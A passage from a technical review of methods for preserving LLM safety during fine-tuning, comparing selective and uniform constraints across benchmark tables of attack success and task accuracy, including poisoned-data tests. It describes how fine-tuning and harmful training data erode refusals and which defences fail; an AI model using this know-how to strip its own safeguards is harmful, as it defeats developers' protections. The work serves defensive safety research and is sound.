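ASAM helped in all four cases, but LoRA, which doesn't use curvature, helped much more. The comparison isn't exact because the methods used different batch sizes and LoRA had a higher learning rate. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples also reduced Llama's MMLU score from 63.1% to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the model had lost far more than its refusals. ASAM flattens the task loss in general rather than targeting the sensitive directions. None of these later methods measures or limits the coupling term (∇g)g itself.

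### Shorter runs and better monitoring

Shorter training limits all the sources of drift. In the t⁴ example, stopping halfway loses about half the progress on y but avoids about 94% of the damage. Lowering the learning rate has the same effect only if the number of steps stays the same, because t depends on the product of the two. SPF's bound, by contrast, shrinks with smaller steps even if the total distance stays the same.

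Monitoring can show when the constraint has stopped working. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracks the projection of the update onto a safety direction and a danger direction at every step. When Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly, the weights drifted steadily along the danger direction as safety fell. Tracking these projections works for unconstrained training but is a poor check on a projection defence, because the reading is zero by construction when the constraint blocks the monitored direction, even if refusals are failing for another reason.

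The loss on held-out refusals is a better warning sign than the number of refusals. If the probability of refusing falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the number of refusals barely changes, but the loss rises tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01. The held-out prompts should be different from those used to estimate the directions, because the constraint may protect refusals on those prompts and few others.

The safety check that Guo and colleagues run after each task takes about five minutes. In 15 checks across five seeds, it triggered their 200-step repair three times, once after law and twice after code, and the repair raised the score from 86.2 to 88.9 on average. Doubling the repair to 400 steps added only 0.2 points. Checking only between tasks could miss a collapse mid-run. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found severe damage after 100 examples, so more frequent checks would be sensible.

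A KL penalty on harmful prompts avoids relying on outdated directions because it compares the current model's outputs with the reference model's at every step. Springer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the loss of alignment equals this KL divergence. A hard limit on it would therefore limit the damage on those prompts whatever path the weights take. The choice of reference model still matters. Guo and colleagues compare against the model left by the previous task, so small losses on each task can still add up.

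## Judging whether selectivity beats a uniform constraint

Most published comparisons test a new selective method and older methods at one setting each, and report one attack success rate and one task accuracy per method. These results can't show whether selectivity helped, because a better-tuned uniform constraint might have done just as well. Datasets, measures and attack settings also vary between papers. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) is a toolkit for running different defences under the same conditions, but a developer still has to decide which runs to compare.

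### What a fair comparison needs

Every constraint has a strength, and a stronger setting usually gives more safety and less learning. Suppose a selective method and three strengths of a uniform penalty give these results:

| Constraint | Attack success (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Selective | 5 | 38 |
| Uniform, weak | 15 | 40 |
| Uniform, medium | 8 | 38.5 |
| Uniform, strong | 4 | 30 |

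Comparing against only the strong uniform setting would suggest that selectivity preserves 8 more points of accuracy. But a line through the uniform results gives an attack success rate of about 7.8% at 38% accuracy, so selectivity's advantage at that accuracy is under 3 points of attack success. The selective method should also be tested at several strengths, since its one setting may be lucky or badly chosen.

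Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue for setting a capability goal first and comparing the safety of models that meet it. They trained four models with plain LoRA and with Safe LoRA, trying several LoRA settings and saving a checkpoint after each of five epochs. For Llama-3.1-8B on school maths, how Safe LoRA compares with plain LoRA depends on the checkpoint.

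| Checkpoint | Maths accuracy (%) | Harmful replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA, most accurate | 68.46 | 6.93 |
| Safe LoRA, most accurate | 67.78 | 3.18 |
| Safe LoRA, safest | 49.73 | 2.50 |

Safe LoRA halved the harmful replies at nearly equal accuracy. The same method appears to lose a lot of accuracy when judged by its safest checkpoint. On science questions with Qwen3-8B, the most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoint was less accurate than plain LoRA and gave more harmful replies.

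Comparing at equal learning also reveals when a constraint reduces misalignment by stopping the model from learning. For example, when Nadaf removed a persona from the activations, the trained behaviour disappeared along with the misalignment.

The selective method should then face at least five alternatives:

- a penalty on total weight distance;
- a KL penalty on the task prompts;
- a KL penalty on the safety prompts that the selective method used to estimate its directions;
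- the same safety examples mixed into the training data;
- a random subspace, matched as described earlier.

The third and fourth matter most. Selective methods usually use a few hundred harmful prompts that a plain penalty doesn't, so when they beat a plain penalty, the safety data may be the only reason.

The alternatives also need tuning. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), a study of how to select training data, chooses the strength of its KL penalty using the geometric mean of two validation accuracies, one on the new task and one on the behaviour to be kept. This rule avoids settings that sacrifice one for the other, since scores of 80 and 20 have a geometric mean of 40, while two scores of 50 have one of 50.

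The comparison needs several seeds because Cao and colleagues saw harmful compliance shift by up to 26 points when only the seed changed. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two methods' three-seed averages has a standard error of about 4 points, so a 3-point advantage would be weak evidence that one method is better.

Comparisons also need more than one safety judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained to answer with a single letter did so even when asked something harmful, and that the safety classifier Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on such a task with plain LoRA raised its harmful rate from 27.01% to 48.74%. Safe LoRA brought the rate down to about 5%, but some of that drop reflects more coherent replies rather than safer ones. Results also depend on the choice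 of prompts, since after maths training Llama-3.1-8B looked much safer than the original model on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

Domingues and colleagues use two judges from different model families. For each judge, they calculate how much fine-tuning changed the scores, then average the two changes, which avoids treating the judges' scales as the same. Their benchmark would suit comparing selective and uniform constraints well, although they trained each model with only one seed.

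An average can also hide failures. If the loss on refusals falls by 0.1 for 90 prompts and rises by 0.9 for the other 10, the average change is zero. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves that a model can satisfy a limit on average safety loss while getting worse on a substantial share of prompts. A comparison should therefore report both the mean and the number of prompts that got worse.

These experiments are feasible at the scale most papers use. Six methods, five strengths and three seeds make 90 runs. Kim and colleagues report that fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on maths takes 39 minutes. At that rate, the 90 runs would take about 59 hours on one GPU, plus time for evaluation and the extra computation that the KL penalties require.

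### The WSR-Tune benchmark

Kim and colleagues' October 2026 paper on WSR-Tune has the widest shared benchmark of selective methods so far. Among the methods it compares with WSR-Tune, Lisa is the closest to a uniform constraint, but Lisa also trains on safety examples. In this benchmark, it alternates 100 steps on safety data with 900 on the task, and its proximal term measures distance from the checkpoint at the last switch. SN-Tune finds and freezes the neurons that matter most for safety, up to 1% of the model's parameters. A variant, RSN-Tune, freezes a narrower set of critical neurons.

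The table gives the average attack success over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak, followed by task accuracy, both as percentages. SafeInstr adds safety examples equal to 10% of the task data, and SEAL keeps the 80% of task examples that seem most compatible with safety.

| Method | Llama-2-7B, maths: attack | Accuracy | Llama-2-7B, news: attack | Accuracy | Qwen-2.5-7B, maths: attack | Accuracy |
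|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 20.78 | 41.17 | 14.45 | 94.0 | 3.62 | 67.32 |
| SafeInstr | 13.55 | 38.44 | – | – | 6.66 | 67.70 |
| SEAL | 12.75 | 38.89 | 6.79 | 92.5 | 4.34 | 70.05 |
| Lisa | 9.95 | 14.40 | 4.64 | 90.8 | 4.16 | 70.89 |
| AsFT | 5.27 | 19.71 | 4.08 | 91.5 | 3.72 | 71.57 |
| SN-Tune | 27.18 | 38.99 | 53.15 | 94.0 | 37.55 | 69.52 |
| RSN-Tune | 20.73 | 40.26 | 51.00 | 94.4 | 38.31 | 71.34 |
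| WSR-Tune | 6.90 | 38.99 | 5.23 | 93.8 | 2.68 | 70.81 |

The most useful comparison is on Llama-2 maths, where four methods reached almost the same accuracy, between 38.4% and 39.0%. WSR-Tune's attack success rate was about half that of SEAL and SafeInstr, and a quarter of SN-Tune's. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, WSR-Tune cut attack success from 10.04% to 1.35% while accuracy rose from 45.94% to 49.58%.

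Lisa and AsFT can't be judged this way on Llama-2 maths, because the model learned so much less with them. In Ponkshe et al.'s tests, the same model solved 20% of maths problems before any maths training, so both methods may have blocked nearly all learning. A weaker setting would have allowed more learning but made the model less safe. Kim and colleagues ran each method at only one strength, so we don't know how much less safe.

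News classification requires much less change to the model, and the gap nearly disappears on this task. Lisa and AsFT lost about 3 points of accuracy and were slightly safer than WSR-Tune. Testing on an easy task can't distinguish a selective constraint from a uniform one, because the model can learn the task under either.

After plain fine-tuning, Qwen-2.5-7B had an attack success rate of only 3.62%, which left little room for a constraint to improve safety. Every method except SN-Tune and RSN-Tune ended within about 3 points of that rate.

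SN-Tune freezes about 1% of the parameters, which should leave training almost unchanged, yet on Llama-3.1-8B attack success was 54.35% with SN-Tune and 9.28% with plain fine-tuning. Something else probably differed between the runs, such as the earlier safety training, so these figures are weak evidence against freezing neurons in general. Kim and colleagues also tried a different neuron-freezing method, based on Wei and colleagues' way of finding safety-critical neurons. On Llama-2 maths, it gave 15.77% attack success and 40.33% accuracy, which was better than plain fine-tuning but much less safe than WSR-Tune.

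### What the benchmark leaves open

Kim and colleagues designed WSR-Tune and ran every competing method themselves. All runs used one seed, and the main tables include neither a plain L² penalty nor a KL penalty. Lisa can't substitute for either because its safety phases may account for most of its effect. The benchmark therefore compares selective methods with each other and with methods that use safety data, but gives little evidence on whether selective constraints beat uniform ones.

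The main results count any reply that doesn't begin with a refusal phrase as a successful attack. When Kim and colleagues re-scored the Llama-2 maths replies with the classifier WildGuard, WSR-Tune's reduction in attack success shrank from 13.9 points to 10.2, but it still had the best trade-off by their measure. They used WildGuard only to detect refusals, so a harmless or garbled reply could still count as a successful attack.

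The overall score adds the drop in attack success to the gain in maths accuracy, both measured in points. This gives a point of safety the same weight as a point of maths, which few developers would accept as a general rule.

AsFT and Lisa trained LoRA modules in these experiments, but the tables compare them with full fine-tuning. The effect of this difference is clearest on competition maths with Llama-3.1-8B.

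| Method | Attack success (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 9.28 | 12.12 |
| WSR-Tune, full fine-tuning | 5.62 | 13.70 |
| Plain LoRA | 5.82 | 25.30 |
| WSR-Tune, LoRA version | 4.18 | 24.00 |
| Safe LoRA | 3.94 | 22.04 |

Plain LoRA, with no safety constraint, was almost as safe as full WSR-Tune and nearly twice as accurate. Full fine-tuning, the baseline, was a poor way to train this model. Among the LoRA runs, selectivity raised safety by 1.6 points and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, but with only one seed, these differences can't be distinguished from chance.

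Mixing safety data into the training data, as SafeInstr does, sometimes worked as well as WSR-Tune. After training on science questions, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 11.22% and an accuracy of 58.45% with SafeInstr, against 11.29% and 58.53% with WSR-Tune. On maths, WSR-Tune's attack success rate was 6.7 points lower than SafeInstr's, but only 1.7 points lower when the safety examples came from a different dataset. Kim and colleagues tested only one share of safety data, so other shares might narrow the gap further or widen it.

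### Selective and uniform constraints side by side

The closest thing to the missing comparison comes from Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*. They trained Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuned it with LoRA on maths, sentiment or code, and tried methods from research on learning tasks in sequence. Four of them cover most of the cases of interest:

- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) here uses Fisher scores from the safety data.
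- A-GEM corrects conflicting task gradients much as SPF does, but protects only a single direction, the current gradient on stored safety examples.
- Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in the model's last hidden states on the task data. It uses no safety data during fine-tuning.
- Dark experience replay (DER) penalises changes in the model's raw output scores on stored harmful prompts. It is close to a KL penalty on safety prompts.

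Alssum and colleagues also tested Lisa, SafeInstr and Safe LoRA. "Poisoned" data had 10% harmful examples. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Clean maths: attack | Accuracy | Clean code: attack | Score | Poisoned maths: attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 | 76.7 | 22.4 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 | – | – |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 20.7 | 16.6 | 20.6 |
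| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 18.9 | 2.7 | 20.4 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 | 2.3 | 20.8 |
| Lisa | 0.0 | 19.6 | – | – | 1.8 | 20.0 |
| SafeInstr | – | – | – | – | 5.8 | 21.4 |
| Safe LoRA | – | – | – | – | 24.4 | 23.0 |

A-GEM and DER both store safety examples, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of the kind of constraint. On clean data they were equally safe. A-GEM solved three more maths problems out of 500 and about three more coding problems, but these differences could easily be due to chance. On poisoned data, DER was much safer and equally accurate. This makes sense because A-GEM only removes the part of a step that conflicts with safety, whereas DER pulls the outputs back after they have moved.

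EWC, the original selective penalty, barely protected refusals on maths and lost more than half of the coding score. Results are reported at only one strength, but improving safety on maths would probably require a stronger penalty and improving learning on code a weaker one, so no single strength would obviously fix both. The known limitations of a diagonal Fisher estimate may explain these results.

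LwF's results on poisoned data look doubtful. Its attack success is identical on clean and poisoned data for all three tasks, which suggests that someone copied one set of figures into the wrong table. With 20% harmful data, its attack success on maths rose to 55.6%, while DER's was 3.5%.

Models trained with the safest methods also refused more harmless requests. After training on poisoned maths data, models refused 18.0% of harmless prompts that look risky with Lisa and 14.4% with DER, compared with 3.0% with LwF and 1.3% with plain LoRA. Alssum and colleagues don't report this rate for A-GEM, so its apparent advantage on clean data could also come with more refusals of harmless requests.

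A uniform constraint on outputs can also be made selective without using weight directions. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) ranks the words in the model's vocabulary by their importance for safety and applies a KL penalty only to the top ones, more strongly to the most important. Comparing this with an ordinary KL penalty on the same prompts would isolate the effect of selectivity in outputs, much as comparing with a matched random subspace does in weights.

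Rankings depend heavily on who runs the test. In tests by Alssum and colleagues, Lisa lowered maths accuracy by 2.4 points compared with plain training on the same poisoned data, and only 1.8% of attacks succeeded. In Kim and colleagues' benchmark, the drop was nearly 22 points compared with plain LoRA. *Safety Anchor* trained Llama-3.1-8B for 20 epochs with 10% harmful data, and there Lisa left 40.4% of replies unsafe and still lost 10.6 points on maths. Zhang and colleagues, who developed GuardSpace, found AsFT the strongest existing defence, with acceptable task performance, but in Kim and colleagues' maths tests on Llama-2 it halved accuracy. Because results vary this much, developers need to test these methods again on their own model and task.

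### Choosing by situation

A developer should first fine-tune with plain LoRA at a moderate learning rate and measure how much safety the model loses. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found several cases where the fine-tuned model was at least as safe as the original, and such cases need no constraint.

If safety falls and the developer has some harmful prompts, the simplest remedy is to add them to the training data, paired with refusals, or to penalise changes in the model's outputs on them. Few prompts are needed. When Alssum and colleagues cut DER's stored examples from 250 to 50, attack success rose only from 2.3% to 3.5%. The set should also include harmless prompts that look risky, paired with helpful answers, to limit needless refusals. If these remedies reduce accuracy too much, GuardSpace or WSR-Tune is worth trying next. Both use the same kind of data and have the best published results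 among the selective methods.

When a developer has no safety data but has both the base and aligned models, Safe LoRA is the most convenient option because it works after training and lets the developer try many thresholds without retraining. The baseline to beat is weight averaging, which doesn't need the base model. A developer with only the aligned model and no safety data is limited to averaging and penalties on task data, though this situation is rare because public sets of harmful prompts can serve as safety data.

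How much the task requires the model to change matters as much as the data. A model can learn sentiment or news classification under almost any constraint, and a uniform one is easier to set up and check. Selectivity has the most to offer on tasks such as maths and code. Zhou and colleagues note that Lisa's proximal term holds back learning because it limits all changes to the weights, and this hurts most on those tasks. A KL penalty on task prompts is a poor choice when the new answers contradict the old ones, as Kaczér and colleagues found with redefined arithmetic operators.

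When the training itself is for safety, the constraint should use general prompts, and the developer should test a KL penalty over a good range of coefficients before trying null-space projection.

Hostile training data needs a different approach. On Alssum and colleagues' poisoned datasets, between 24.4% and 72.4% of attacks still succeeded against Safe LoRA. *Safety Anchor* reports that limits on weight distance and limits on particular directions both failed under sustained harmful training. Holding the final hidden states in place on eight harmful prompts worked much better. On average, 5.7% of replies were unsafe, compared with 70.7% after plain fine-tuning, and task performance did not fall. Safety examples are still worth including, because SafeInstr, which adds them to the training data, cut attack success from 76.7% to 5.8% in Alssum and colleagues' maths test. However, Zhou and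 colleagues cite evidence that safety examples help little once the training data contains harmful ones.

A company that fine-tunes models on customers' data should therefore screen the data first and directly constrain the model's outputs on harmful prompts. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026) penalises changes in the scores of safety-related tokens, with a stronger penalty for high-risk data than for harmless data. None of these defences helps if the attacker has the weights and runs the training, because the attacker can leave the constraint out.
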